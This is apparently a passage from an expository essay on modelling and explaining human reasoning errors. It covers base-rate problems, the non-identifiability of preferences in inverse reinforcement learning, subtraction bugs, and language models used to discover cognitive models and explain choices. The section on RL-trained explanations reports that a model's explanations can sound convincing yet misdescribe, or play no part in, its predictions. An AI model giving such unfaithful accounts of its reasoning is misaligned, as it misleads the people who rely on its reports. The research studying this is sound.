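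Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, illustrate the general problem with astronomy. Early Earth-centred and sun-centred models predicted very similar positions for the planets, and most observations of the stars didn't favour either model. For example, the stars look the same size all year, which fits the Earth-centred model if they are all equally far from the Earth, and the sun-centred model if they are extremely far away. Observations of Venus did distinguish the two models. Oktar and colleagues point out that researchers now have methods for finding the cases on which two systems disagree most, at least in simple areas such as the perception of faces. To use these methods on the mammogram problem, someone first has to think of the rival rules, and if the doctor's real rule isn't among them, the chosen cases may not reveal it.

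### Theories that agree in every case

The psychologist John Anderson argued in *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that some rival theories would pass exactly the same behavioural tests. At the time, psychologists disagreed about whether people think partly in picture-like images or only in sentence-like descriptions. Anderson reasoned that a theory of thinking needs both a representation and a process that operates on it, and that a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

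Suppose one theory holds that people apply a process P to images. Let T be a translation that turns each image into a description without losing anything. A rival theory can then hold that people store descriptions and apply the process

P′ = T ∘ P ∘ T⁻¹

which means translating the description back into an image, applying P and translating the result into a description again. The two theories predict the same answer in every case.

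The doctors who ignore the prevalence could differ in this way. One might divide 0.80 by 0.896, while another might imagine equal numbers of sick and healthy women and judge what share of those who test positive are sick. Both would get 89% in the original problem and 84% in the changed one.

Critics replied that such a translation isn't always possible, and that the imitation might need far more steps than the original. Anderson accepted that efficiency or evidence from the brain could favour one theory over another. His argument matters little for predicting errors, because two theories that agree on every changed case are equally useful. But it limits how literally we should take any account of the steps. A diagram might help the doctor who pictures crowds more than the one who divides, but a theorist could then adjust the rival theory to predict that too.

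### When the person's goal is also unknown

The doctor clearly wants the right probability. The Diplomacy players who suspected too many lies are harder to interpret, because they might have misjudged the odds or preferred to be careful. AI researchers face this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer what people want from what they do.

Most methods assume that people either act perfectly or make random mistakes. Those that allow mistakes usually assume "Boltzmann rationality", where the probability of each action is proportional to e^Q and Q is the action's value to the person. People then choose better actions more often, but no mistake is systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline.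 She probably underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, but she may have overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. We can't tell which by assuming that her mistakes are random.

In a 2015 essay, Christiano set aside the practical difficulties and described an "easy goal inference problem". Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the task is to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano considered this problem wide open, and thought it would be very hard even when the person was making simple decisions in a toy world.

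The table already predicts the person's judgements perfectly, so greater accuracy can't help. An AI that relied on it could imitate the person exactly, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, the AI would need to know which parts of their behaviour to discard, so in Christiano's view the model of mistakes is the main part of the problem. He accepted that a crude model is good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but doubted that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

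### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that Christiano's problem can't be solved from behaviour alone. They write π for a person's policy, which is what the person does in every situation. They split it into a reward function R, which scores each action by how much the person wants it, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

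Take a judge who jails defendants with good records and releases those with bad ones. The natural account is that she wants defendants to appear in court and misjudges who will. But other pairs fit equally well:

- **Indifferent.** The judge wants nothing, so R is zero everywhere. Her planner outputs π whatever the reward function is.
- **Greedy.** R gives 1 to whatever the judge does and 0 to anything else, and her planner always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
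- **Anti-greedy.** R gives −1 to whatever the judge does and 0 to anything else, and her planner always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In fact, any reward function at all can fit any behaviour, if we pair it with a planner that ignores it and outputs π.

On the greedy account the judge is fully rational, while on the anti-greedy account every decision she makes is a mistake. Both accounts predict her decisions perfectly, even in untested situations, so changing the case doesn't help tell them apart, although it did help with the mammogram problem. This is why Rambachan had to rule out some preferences before he could call a bail judge's decisions mistaken.

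An AI that had to act on such inferences could do great harm. An earlier theorem, cited by Armstrong and Mindermann, implies that whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the human behaviour would make the AI's shortfall at least half the worst possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Surprisingly, scientists' usual preference for simple theories doesn't help rule out the greedy account, even though that account looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has two steps.

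First, any pair that fits the behaviour can also generate it, because a program can feed the reward function into the planner. This adds only a short instruction of length c₁, so

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

Second, a program for π needs only a short addition, of length c₂, to become a program for any of the three contrived pairs. For the greedy pair, the addition is roughly "score 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise, then choose the action with the highest score". So

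K(contrived pair) ≤ K(π) + c₂ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂

This holds for every pair (p, R) that fits, including the true one, so the contrived pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest possible account.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite either. If −p is the planner that does with R what p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so the pair (−p, −R) predicts the same behaviour as (p, R) and needs only a few extra symbols. For example, the decisions of a judge who wants defendants to appear and usually succeeds can be explained almost as simply by saying that she wants them to abscond and usually fails.

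Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true account is considerably more complex than the contrived ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. They argue that a realistic account has to include how strong each bias is and when it applies. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the influence seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account must specify how much of each price was a mistake, while the greedy account only has to reproduce the prices.

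The proof has a loophole, since someone could invent a programming language that expresses the true account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would be unreasonable, though what makes a language reasonable is an open question. They also consider other measures of simplicity, but counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the contrived pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't exclude them either, because each contrived pair has one trivial part.

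Another objection is that the argument proves too much. A computer's files are also a convenient description of the states of its transistors, and many strange ways of assigning files to transistors would fit those states, yet nobody concludes that computers have no files. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorem shows that people have no goals. But assumptions are still needed, because someone has to specify what counts as a file.

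Evidence about the reasoning inside a person's head could help identify their goal. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above 50%, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's confident behaviour and calls when it is below 50%, she wants to lose. She calls either way, but a researcher who could see her reasoning could tell which goal she has. To do this with a real person, the researcher would have to know which brain activity represents her estimated chance of winning.

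### Adding assumptions about how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann say that an observer can make progress on this problem only with "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about what people want or how they reason that observation alone can't supply. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested a set of such assumptions in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*. They assumed that people can confuse their goals, plan short-sightedly and fumble their actions, and they built a model that infers a person's most likely goal from what that person does.

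In one experiment, participants watched a character move through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one video, the character wasted a key and could no longer reach the red gem. People and the new model still inferred that the character wanted the red gem. A standard model that allowed only for random mistakes shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the character could reach without a key. In the other experiment, a character stacked lettered blocks to spell a word. When it spelled "paer", people and the new model inferred that it meant "pear", but the standard model favoured "reap", which took fewer moves to spell from there.

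The new model's inferences correlated strongly with people's average judgements, at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. But the samples were small (18 and 27 people after exclusions), and Alanqary and colleagues tuned the model's settings to fit the same judgements. They also listed the possible goals in advance and designed most of the videos around the kinds of mistake in the model. The results suggest that the right assumptions make the problem manageable in a small world, but they don't show that these three kinds of mistake are enough to explain the errors of a judge or a doctor.

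The participants could also infer a goal without being able to explain the mistake. When asked, 81% of people in the maze experiment and 70% in the block experiment noticed a mistake, but they correctly identified fumbled actions only 20% of the time.

### Learning the biases from data

People may have biases that no researcher has thought to include in a model, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to predict a person's moves from a maze and a reward function. They used simulated people so that they would know the true goals. Some of these simulated people planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or easily tempted by small rewards nearby. Each type also had a version that made random mistakes.

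Learning without any assumptions is impossible in theory, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar mazes. They added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the network the demonstrator's true goals for 7,000 of the 8,000 mazes, so that it could learn how the demonstrator plans from these and infer the goals in the rest. In the other, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to rational, and trained the network to plan perfectly before training it on any of the demonstrator's behaviour.

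For each method, they worked out the best plan for the inferred goals and measured how much of the maximum true reward it would earn. The table also gives the share of an optimal demonstrator's moves that each method predicted correctly when the goals stayed the same but the walls of the maze moved:

| Planner | Reward earned (average over all demonstrators) | Moves predicted (optimal demonstrator) |
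|---|---|---|
| Learned, with some goals known | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Learned, starting from perfect planning | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Assumed to make random mistakes | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Assumed to be perfect | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Learned, with neither further assumption | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The method in the last row predicted moves best, but the goals it inferred were almost worthless. Its planner and reward function were wrong separately and right in combination, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect. This is unusually direct evidence that a system can predict behaviour in new situations better than its rivals and still misrepresent what the person was trying to do. (All the prediction scores are fairly low because several moves are often equally good.)

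Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planning method, the inferred goals earned 98.1% of the maximum reward for perfect demonstrators, compared with about 87% when the network learned from known goals. But the exact method earned only 8.7% when the same demonstrators also made random mistakes, because it assumed they made none. The experiment tested only simulated people in simple mazes, and these simulated people used a single planner throughout. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks.

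In a later interview on Filan's podcast AXRP, Shah said he was fairly confident that an AI couldn't rely only on a reward function learned from behaviour. He expected a helpful AI to use many other sources too, such as asking people what they want. Filan mentioned that researchers in economics experiments can make the assumption of known goals more realistic by paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning that one does, so if people care only about winning, the researcher knows how much they value each outcome.

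### When the assumptions are wrong

A wrong assumption about mistakes can produce a confident but false conclusion about goals. Steinhardt and Evans simulated Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last one. A rational person would write it on the first day or not at all. After six days of waiting, a model that assumed she was rational apart from random mistakes therefore assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finished it on the last day, the model treated her whole history as random, and its estimate returned to roughly its original value. A model that also allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

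Predictive accuracy may not reveal the mistake. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal, but is slightly wrong about how the work contributes to it, could easily be less accurate. The first model would fail badly if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because it would predict that the person carries on with the boring work.

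Steinhardt and Evans doubt that enough varied data would correct this. They give the example of Bob, a smoker who would continue to smoke even if a perfectly effective treatment were available. He may be in denial about the risks or believe that he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well across a wide range of situations, but it may be false. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to choices people make after long reflection, though they acknowledge that it is difficult to turn this into a safe and practical method.

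Filan raised a related objection in his interview with Shah. An observer who sees someone eat cake need not conclude that the person doesn't care about their health, because the observer can also see them put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that an observer who assumes perfect rationality would conclude that the person dislikes violent accidents but doesn't mind dying of whatever cake causes. The observer can always avoid admitting that the person made a mistake by adding finer and finer preferences. Taken to the extreme, this gives the greedy account of the judge.

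But a bias can help an observer who knows about it to infer what someone wants. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards they preferred, so an observer couldn't learn their preference from their choice. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward they want more. An observer who knew about the optimism could learn the preference from this mistake.

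### How people manage it

People seem to do what the theorem rules out. If a stranger turns red, shouts and throws a punch, everyone can tell that he is angry. In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong argues that people can do this because they share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour. Evolution gave people similar mental processes for judging one another, and they use many of the same processes to judge themselves. One person's view of another's goals therefore tends to match the other's own view.

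Armstrong proposes explicitly assuming that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about the other. This assumption would exclude the contrived accounts, since nobody believes that a judge hates every decision she makes. Its weakness is that people's judgements differ. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. People also have blind spots about their own biases, and many biases were discovered only recently.

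In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong argues that preferences and biases together contain more information than behaviour does, so the missing information has to come from another source. He suggests that if an AI understood human concepts well, it might be enough to point it to a collection of psychology research and have it treat the research as roughly true.

This suggestion seems more practical now that language models learn from so much human writing, which includes many opinions about what other people wanted and where they went wrong. A model that predicts these opinions well has access to the shared assumptions that Armstrong describes. But it is predicting human judgements about human errors, and those judgements can also be wrong. It might do well on the errors of angry strangers and procrastinating students but badly on mistakes that nobody has noticed.

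### Are the biases errors at all?

We can know a person's goal and the steps in their reasoning and still disagree about whether the result is an error. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981) that experiments can't show people to be irrational by nature. He held that the rules of good reasoning rest on what ordinary people find convincing on reflection, so it makes no sense to use those rules to condemn ordinary reasoning as a whole. He thought experiments can reveal slips or a lack of mathematical training, but that sometimes they reveal only that the researcher has applied the wrong rule.

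In Cohen's example, a patient has either disease A or disease B, and A is 19 times as common. A test that is right 80% of the time indicates B. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the patient has B is 4/23, or about 17%. Cohen held that the patient should still choose the treatment for B, because the patient wants to know about their own case, not about the long-run success of a policy for many patients.

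Cohen's argument is hard to accept if the patient wants the right treatment. Among 1,000 such patients, 950 have A and 50 have B. The test indicates B for 190 of the patients with A and 40 of those with B, so following it would give 190 of those 230 patients the wrong treatment. The argument is stronger when a particular patient differs from the group in a way that makes the general prevalence irrelevant. A doctor who ignores the prevalence for that reason isn't making the same mistake as one who has forgotten it, even if both give the same answer.

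Gigerenzer raised different objections to Kahneman and Tversky's work, one of which concerned their best-known example. People read about Linda, who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice, and most rate "Linda is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". This breaks a rule of probability, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer argued that some respected theories of probability don't apply to single events such as Linda's occupation, and that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible". When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, far fewer people make the mistake.

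Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had already reported the effect of asking for counts, and that other errors persist when questions use counts. They had asked people which statement about Linda they would bet on, and more than half still chose the less likely one. This result is strong evidence of a real error, because the bet doesn't depend on what "probable" means and anyone who wants to win should choose "bank teller". The rest of the original effect may well be partly due to wording, as Gigerenzer suspected.

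Gigerenzer's other main objection, which matters more for explanation, was that labels like "representativeness" are too vague to count as models of how people think. Kahneman and Tversky had attributed the Linda answers to representativeness, meaning that people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype. They pointed out that one group of people can rate how similar Linda is to each description, and that these ratings predict another group's probability judgements. That makes the theory testable, but it is a partial explanation by the standard used here because it doesn't specify how people judge similarity.

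Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend a third position in *Resource-rational analysis* (2020). They ask what the best way of thinking would be for someone with limited time and mental capacity. If h is a method of thinking that the person's brain can carry out, the resource-rational method is the one that maximises

E[value of the result − cost of the time and effort]

A method can be the best available by this measure and still give wrong answers. For example, people who estimate a number often start from an initial guess and adjust it too little. Each adjustment improves the estimate but takes time, so at some point another one isn't worth the time. Stopping there leaves the estimate biased towards the initial guess.

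A researcher who can choose the costs freely can make any behaviour look optimal, which again resembles the greedy account. Armstrong and Mindermann add that justifying a bias as optimal for our ancestors' environment requires assuming that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they consider certainly false. Lieder and Griffiths' approach is convincing only where researchers can determine the costs independently and test a new prediction.

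Lieder, Griffiths and two colleagues did this for the biased estimates in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). They varied the penalties for taking time and for being wrong. People adjusted less when the time penalty was higher and more when the error penalty was higher. Their estimates were still factually wrong, but the errors shrank under the conditions the theory predicted.

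## Can machines explain human errors in a way that can be tested?

The theory of biased estimates passed a test by predicting how people's errors would change when the penalties changed. We can test an explanation of one person's mistakes in a similar way. Suppose a child answers 305 − 128 with 223, when the correct answer is 177. Like the pupil described earlier, the child may be taking the smaller digit from the larger one in every column: 8 − 5 = 3, 2 − 0 = 2 and 3 − 1 = 2. If so, the child should answer 412 − 137 with 325, when the correct answer is 275.

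A child who had made a careless slip would probably get 412 − 137 right, or get it wrong in some unrelated way, so an answer of 325 is hard to dismiss as coincidence. The test counts only if nobody used the new problem to find the explanation.

Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a computer system that finds such faulty rules, which they called bugs. They wanted to identify students' mistakes and explain why students make them. Their system represents a skill as a network of smaller procedures, such as borrowing from the next column, and a bug is a faulty version of one of these procedures. Bugs can combine. A child who answers 671 − 28 with 557 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger and also subtracting one from any digit with nothing beneath it.

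The group used its systems to analyse the work of thousands of students and compiled a large catalogue of subtraction bugs. Brown and VanLehn called it a deliberately ad hoc theory, since it lists the bugs without explaining why children have these and not others. They then developed "repair theory", which is meant to predict which bugs will occur among students who are learning a skill. In this theory, a student who gets stuck partway through a procedure patches it and carries on. For example, a child who hasn't learned to borrow can't do 5 − 8, so may do 8 − 5 instead.

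According to *The Trouble With Error Patterns* by Orey and Burton (a different Burton), published in 1992, programs that diagnose subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have had bugs that nobody had catalogued, and others may have changed their method from one sum to the next. Subtraction is also an unusually easy case, because the correct procedure is short and a child does many sums with it. Researchers have since looked for ways to find readable rules in messier behaviour.

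### Using a good predictor to find what a theory misses

One approach uses an opaque but accurate judgement predictor to criticise a theory that people can read. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), by Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, applied it to the Moral Machine, a collection of more than 10 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should hit when it can't avoid a collision. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, summarise the method, which works roughly as follows:

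1. Train a machine-learning model to predict people's decisions as accurately as possible.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same decisions.
3. Look for cases where the two disagree, and work out what the readable model is missing.
4. Add the missing feature and repeat until the readable model predicts about as well as the opaque one.

People's actual decisions are a noisy test of the readable model. If 20 people face a dilemma and 12 choose one option, chance alone could easily have moved that 60% by ten points in either direction. A predictor trained on millions of decisions averages out much of this noise, so its disagreements with the readable model are more likely to reflect real patterns.

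Ho and Griffiths report that the method revealed features that the opaque model had discovered. The Moral Machine has no agreed right answers, so these features explain judgements rather than errors. The method would work the same way on judgements with known answers, such as the bail judges' predictions. However, it depends on someone recognising what the problem cases have in common, and it can't find a pattern that the opaque predictor has missed.

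Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, built the theory into the predictor instead. They studied choices between gambles, such as $27 for certain against a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. Under expected utility theory, people choose a gamble with a probability proportional to

exp( Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ) )

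where pᵢ is the probability of receiving the amount xᵢ, and u is how much the person values that amount. Psychologists usually choose a formula for u. Peterson and colleagues let a neural network learn its shape from people's choices. For prospect theory, they replaced pᵢ with π(pᵢ), so that a network could also learn how people distort probabilities. Each network finds the best version of its theory, and any remaining gap between it and an unrestricted network is a failure of the theory's basic assumptions.

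Machine learning needs a lot of data to predict people's choices between gambles better than psychological models do. In a 2015 competition with 90 pairs of gambles for training, psychological models mostly beat standard machine learning. In a later competition with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine-learning models won. Peterson and colleagues collected choices on more than 10,000 pairs, and an unrestricted neural network trained on the full set beat every existing theory.

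Reichman and colleagues explain that prospect theory could match the unrestricted network if people's distortion of probabilities and dislike of losses were allowed to depend on the context. This suggests that people don't value each gamble separately and then compare the two values, which would rule out explanations that assume they do. But the modified theory still doesn't specify the steps people take to reach a choice.

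In *Centaur* (2024), the preprint about the model of that name, researchers used a language model to explain how people in one study chose between options with several attributes. They gave DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason step by step, a transcript of each participant's session and asked it to explain the participant's strategy to an expert in less than 200 words. Researchers can turn such an explanation into a formal model and look for choices that Centaur predicts but the formal model doesn't. An explanation that merely sounds good should fail this comparison, at least on tasks where Centaur is accurate.

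### Short programs and very small networks

A language model can also search for the theory itself. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used data from three species on a classic task in which an individual learns from rewards which options are worth choosing. Researchers usually model such learning by giving each option a value V and updating it after each reward r:

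V_new = V_old + α(r − V_old)

Here α is the learning rate. If an option has a value of 0.5, α is 0.2 and the option gives a reward of 1, its value rises to 0.6. Researchers then improve the model by hand, for instance by letting an option's value fade while the person isn't choosing it. This version predicts that someone will neglect a good option she hasn't tried for a while, which is a mistake if she wants as much reward as possible.

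Castro and colleagues automated these improvements with FunSearch, a tool that evolves computer programs. A language model rewrites a program that predicts choices, and the tool scores the new version by the probability it assigns to the choices in the data. The language model then rewrites the high-scoring programs further. For each species, the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best existing models.

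The programs can also simulate choices. In a thread about the work, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), the team reports that the simulated choices reproduce the scientifically important features of the real data. This is a harder test than predicting the next choice, and Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did poorly on it. The team also found a trade-off between accuracy and readability, and chose its final programs mostly for accuracy. A psychologist who wanted an explanation might prefer a slightly less accurate program that is easier to follow.

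Castro and colleagues present the programs as hypotheses about cognition, which seems right because a search that keeps the best-fitting of many programs may find one that fits for the wrong reasons. Later systems are designed to reduce this risk. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes DataDIVER, which searches for programs that are simple as well as accurate. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) adds checks that human modellers normally carry out.

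Researchers can also get a readable model by making a neural network small enough to inspect completely. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that recurrent networks with one to four units often beat classical models of how people and animals learn to make decisions. A recurrent network carries information from one choice to the next. In a network with one unit, that information is a single number, so researchers can plot how each combination of choice and reward changes it.

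If one to four numbers are enough to predict someone's choices well, those choices depend on very little of the past, or on a very compressed summary of it. The plot still needs interpretation, because a number that rises after a reward might stand for the value of an option, the person's confidence or a habit. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* also argues that methods of this kind fix much of the model's structure in advance, so they may miss mechanisms that don't fit it.

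### Rewarding a language model for useful explanations

Most people find programs and plots hard to read. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a fairly small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to explain choices in ordinary English. They used the gambles that Peterson and colleagues had collected, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing.

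For each problem, the model wrote twelve responses, each with an explanation followed by the percentage of people it expected to choose each gamble. Each response earned

reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

plus up to 0.5 for following the required format. Training then made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Nobody graded the explanations, so training could favour a better explanation only if it led to a better prediction.

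Training reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.0694 to 0.0148, so its predictions were typically off by about 12 percentage points instead of about 26. Two versions that learned to predict without explaining did about equally well (0.0144 and 0.0155). Peterson and colleagues' best model was more accurate than all of these, with an error of 0.0113. It combined several classic theories and took the amounts and probabilities as numbers instead of text.

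Most of the explanations covered expected value (the average payout) and risk aversion, which each made up roughly 29% to 36% of the ideas in the model's text. Loss aversion and a preference for certainty were the next most common. Zhu and colleagues suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to the rational side of people's choices.

### Real reasons or plausible stories?

Such explanations can mislead in two ways. The explanation might play no part in how the model reaches its prediction. Or the model might rely on the explanation, but the explanation might misdescribe what people did.

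Zhu and colleagues tested the first possibility by swapping explanations. They removed the final percentages from each response, gave the explanation to the other model and asked that model to finish the prediction. The table shows the mean squared errors:

| Model making the prediction | With its own explanation | With the other model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
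| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

When the trained model was given the untrained model's explanation, it did as badly as the untrained model, so the explanations do affect its predictions. But they may help partly by stating the answer, because removing the percentages still leaves sentences such as "most people will prefer the safe option". Zhu and colleagues list a concluding prediction among the common types of passage in the explanations.

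They also asked the two versions that had learned to predict without explaining to give explanations. The untrained model's error was 0.0785 when it used one version's explanations and 0.0728 when it used the other's, no better than with its own. So a model can predict people's choices well but give explanations that don't help predict them. This is a good reason not to treat a model's explanation as a report of what it has learned about people unless someone has tested it.

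To check whether the explanations describe people correctly, researchers need cases where they know how the choices were made. Zhu and colleagues created several such cases by replacing the human data with invented choices. When the invented choices always favored the gamble with the higher average payout, the model's explanations soon focused on average payouts, although some still mentioned risk aversion.

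In the most revealing dataset, the invented choosers ignored money and preferred gambles with fewer possible outcomes. Two thirds of them chose a gamble with one outcome over a gamble with two. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly, with a reward of nearly 0.97 out of 1. Its explanations mentioned complexity more often as training went on, but complexity rose only from about 16th to about 6th place among the ideas mentioned. The higher-ranked ideas had played no part in producing the data.

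Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations adapt to the data, and they attribute the leftover ideas to the prompt, which told the model it was predicting people. Both points are reasonable, but a psychologist who read these explanations without knowing the rule would have got a mostly wrong account, even though the model's predictions were almost perfect. The explanations of real choices, where nobody knows the rule, could be wrong in the same way.

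Human approval is a weak check on this. Twenty volunteers, mostly graduate students and researchers, compared explanations from before and after training and found the later ones more reasonable 61.5% of the time. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which acted as an expert judge, levelled off after the first of three passes through the data and then fell slightly. The predictions kept improving, so how convincing an explanation is evidently differs from how useful it is for prediction.

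Explanations from this method are also limited to ideas the model already has. Zhu and colleagues think that a language model from before prospect theory probably wouldn't discover it through this training. The method also depends on how capable the model is. When they repeated the experiment with the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the version that gave explanations had an error of 0.0526, about three times that of the versions that only predicted. The weaker model rarely worked out the average payouts, so having to explain itself made its predictions worse.

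### Wrong answers as faulty programs

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea behind the subtraction bugs to much harder problems, puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, cell by cell.

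In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third.

Earlier researchers had noticed that people's wrong answers to ARC puzzles make some sense. *Fast and flexible* (2021) found that people usually got most features of the answer right, but that this was hard to measure. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) sorted a sample of errors by hand into careless mistakes, signs of giving up and near misses by people who had grasped the idea. Sorting thousands of errors by hand would take far too long, and a label such as "near miss" doesn't predict what answer someone will give.

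LeGris and colleagues represent each wrong answer as the output of a slightly faulty program. They find the programs as follows:

1. They start with a program for the correct rule, in a language with 160 basic functions, such as rotating a grid or finding the most common colour. People had already written programs for 400 of the puzzles, and one of Google's Gemini models wrote correct programs for another 361.
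2. They give a Gemini model the puzzle, the correct program and one wrong answer. The model proposes changes to a few lines that should make the program produce that answer. It makes fifteen attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines.
3. They apply the changes, remove any lines that no longer affect the result and run the program.
4. They keep the program only if its output matches the wrong answer. For grids of ten or more cells, they allow up to two cells to differ, because people sometimes click on the wrong cell.

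The last step makes this much more trustworthy than asking a language model what went wrong, because even a plausible proposal is rejected unless the program runs and reproduces the person's mistake.

The answers come from H-ARC, a dataset in which more than 1,700 people had up to three tries at each ARC puzzle they attempted. LeGris and colleagues left out blank grids, copies of the grids on display and answers within two cells of being correct. This left 6,261 distinct wrong answers from 7,402 attempts at 723 puzzles. The method found at least one matching program for 49.1% of the attempts, or 42.7% if every cell has to match.

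For comparison, the researchers tried every possible change to a single line of the human-written programs, more than 16 million in all. These changes reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts at those puzzles, while the language model's proposals reproduced about 52%. Many mistakes evidently take more than one change to reproduce, and trying every combination of changes would be impossible.

A program is unlikely to match a mistake by chance, because even a three-by-three grid has a billion possible colourings. So around half of these mistakes look like the result of a rule close to the correct one. The other half may include mistakes that followed no rule and mistakes that followed a rule too different from the correct one for the method to find. The method replaces lines and never makes a program longer, so it will tend to miss rules that people made too complicated.

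### What the faulty programs have in common

The faulty programs are shorter than the correct ones, which suggests that people often settle on a rule that is too simple. But the method itself tends to shorten programs, so LeGris and colleagues measured this tendency by running it with the correct answers in place of the wrong ones. For puzzles with human-written programs, the programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, and those for correct answers were 5.2% shorter. For the other puzzles, the figures were 24.3% and 2.7%.

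In one puzzle, the solver must find which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern fits the cells around it. Some people apparently just flipped the pattern or turned it upside down. In the correct program, replacing the search with a fixed flip makes fourteen lines unnecessary.

LeGris and colleagues also ran each faulty program on the examples that people had seen:

- In 20.9% of the attempts they could reproduce, the program gave the right output for some of the examples but not all.
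- In 1.7%, it was right on every example and differed from the official rule only on the new grid. These people arguably made no mistake, since the examples supported their rule as well as the official one.
- In the remaining 77.4%, it was wrong on every example.

Programs that fit only some of the examples fit the first example or examples about twice as often as the last (35.8% versus 16.4%). People may stop checking once a rule seems good enough, which psychologists call satisficing. But LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle designers tend to put the simplest examples first, so a rule that ignores a later complication would fit the early examples anyway.

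The 77.4% deserves more attention than it gets in the paper, because it is odd for someone to infer a rule from examples that all contradict it. Some of these people may have found a good rule and then misapplied it to the new grid. A program that builds that mistake into the rule would repeat it on the examples, where the person might not have made it. In other cases, the program may not be the rule the person had in mind.

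A Gemini model also sorted the faulty programs by type of mistake. On the puzzles with human-written programs, 45.2% of reproduced attempts used the wrong feature to decide something, as with the rightmost shape. Another 11.9% left out part of the procedure, and 10.8% applied the wrong kind of change to the right part of the grid. The model couldn't classify 22.3%.

### Do machines make the same mistakes?

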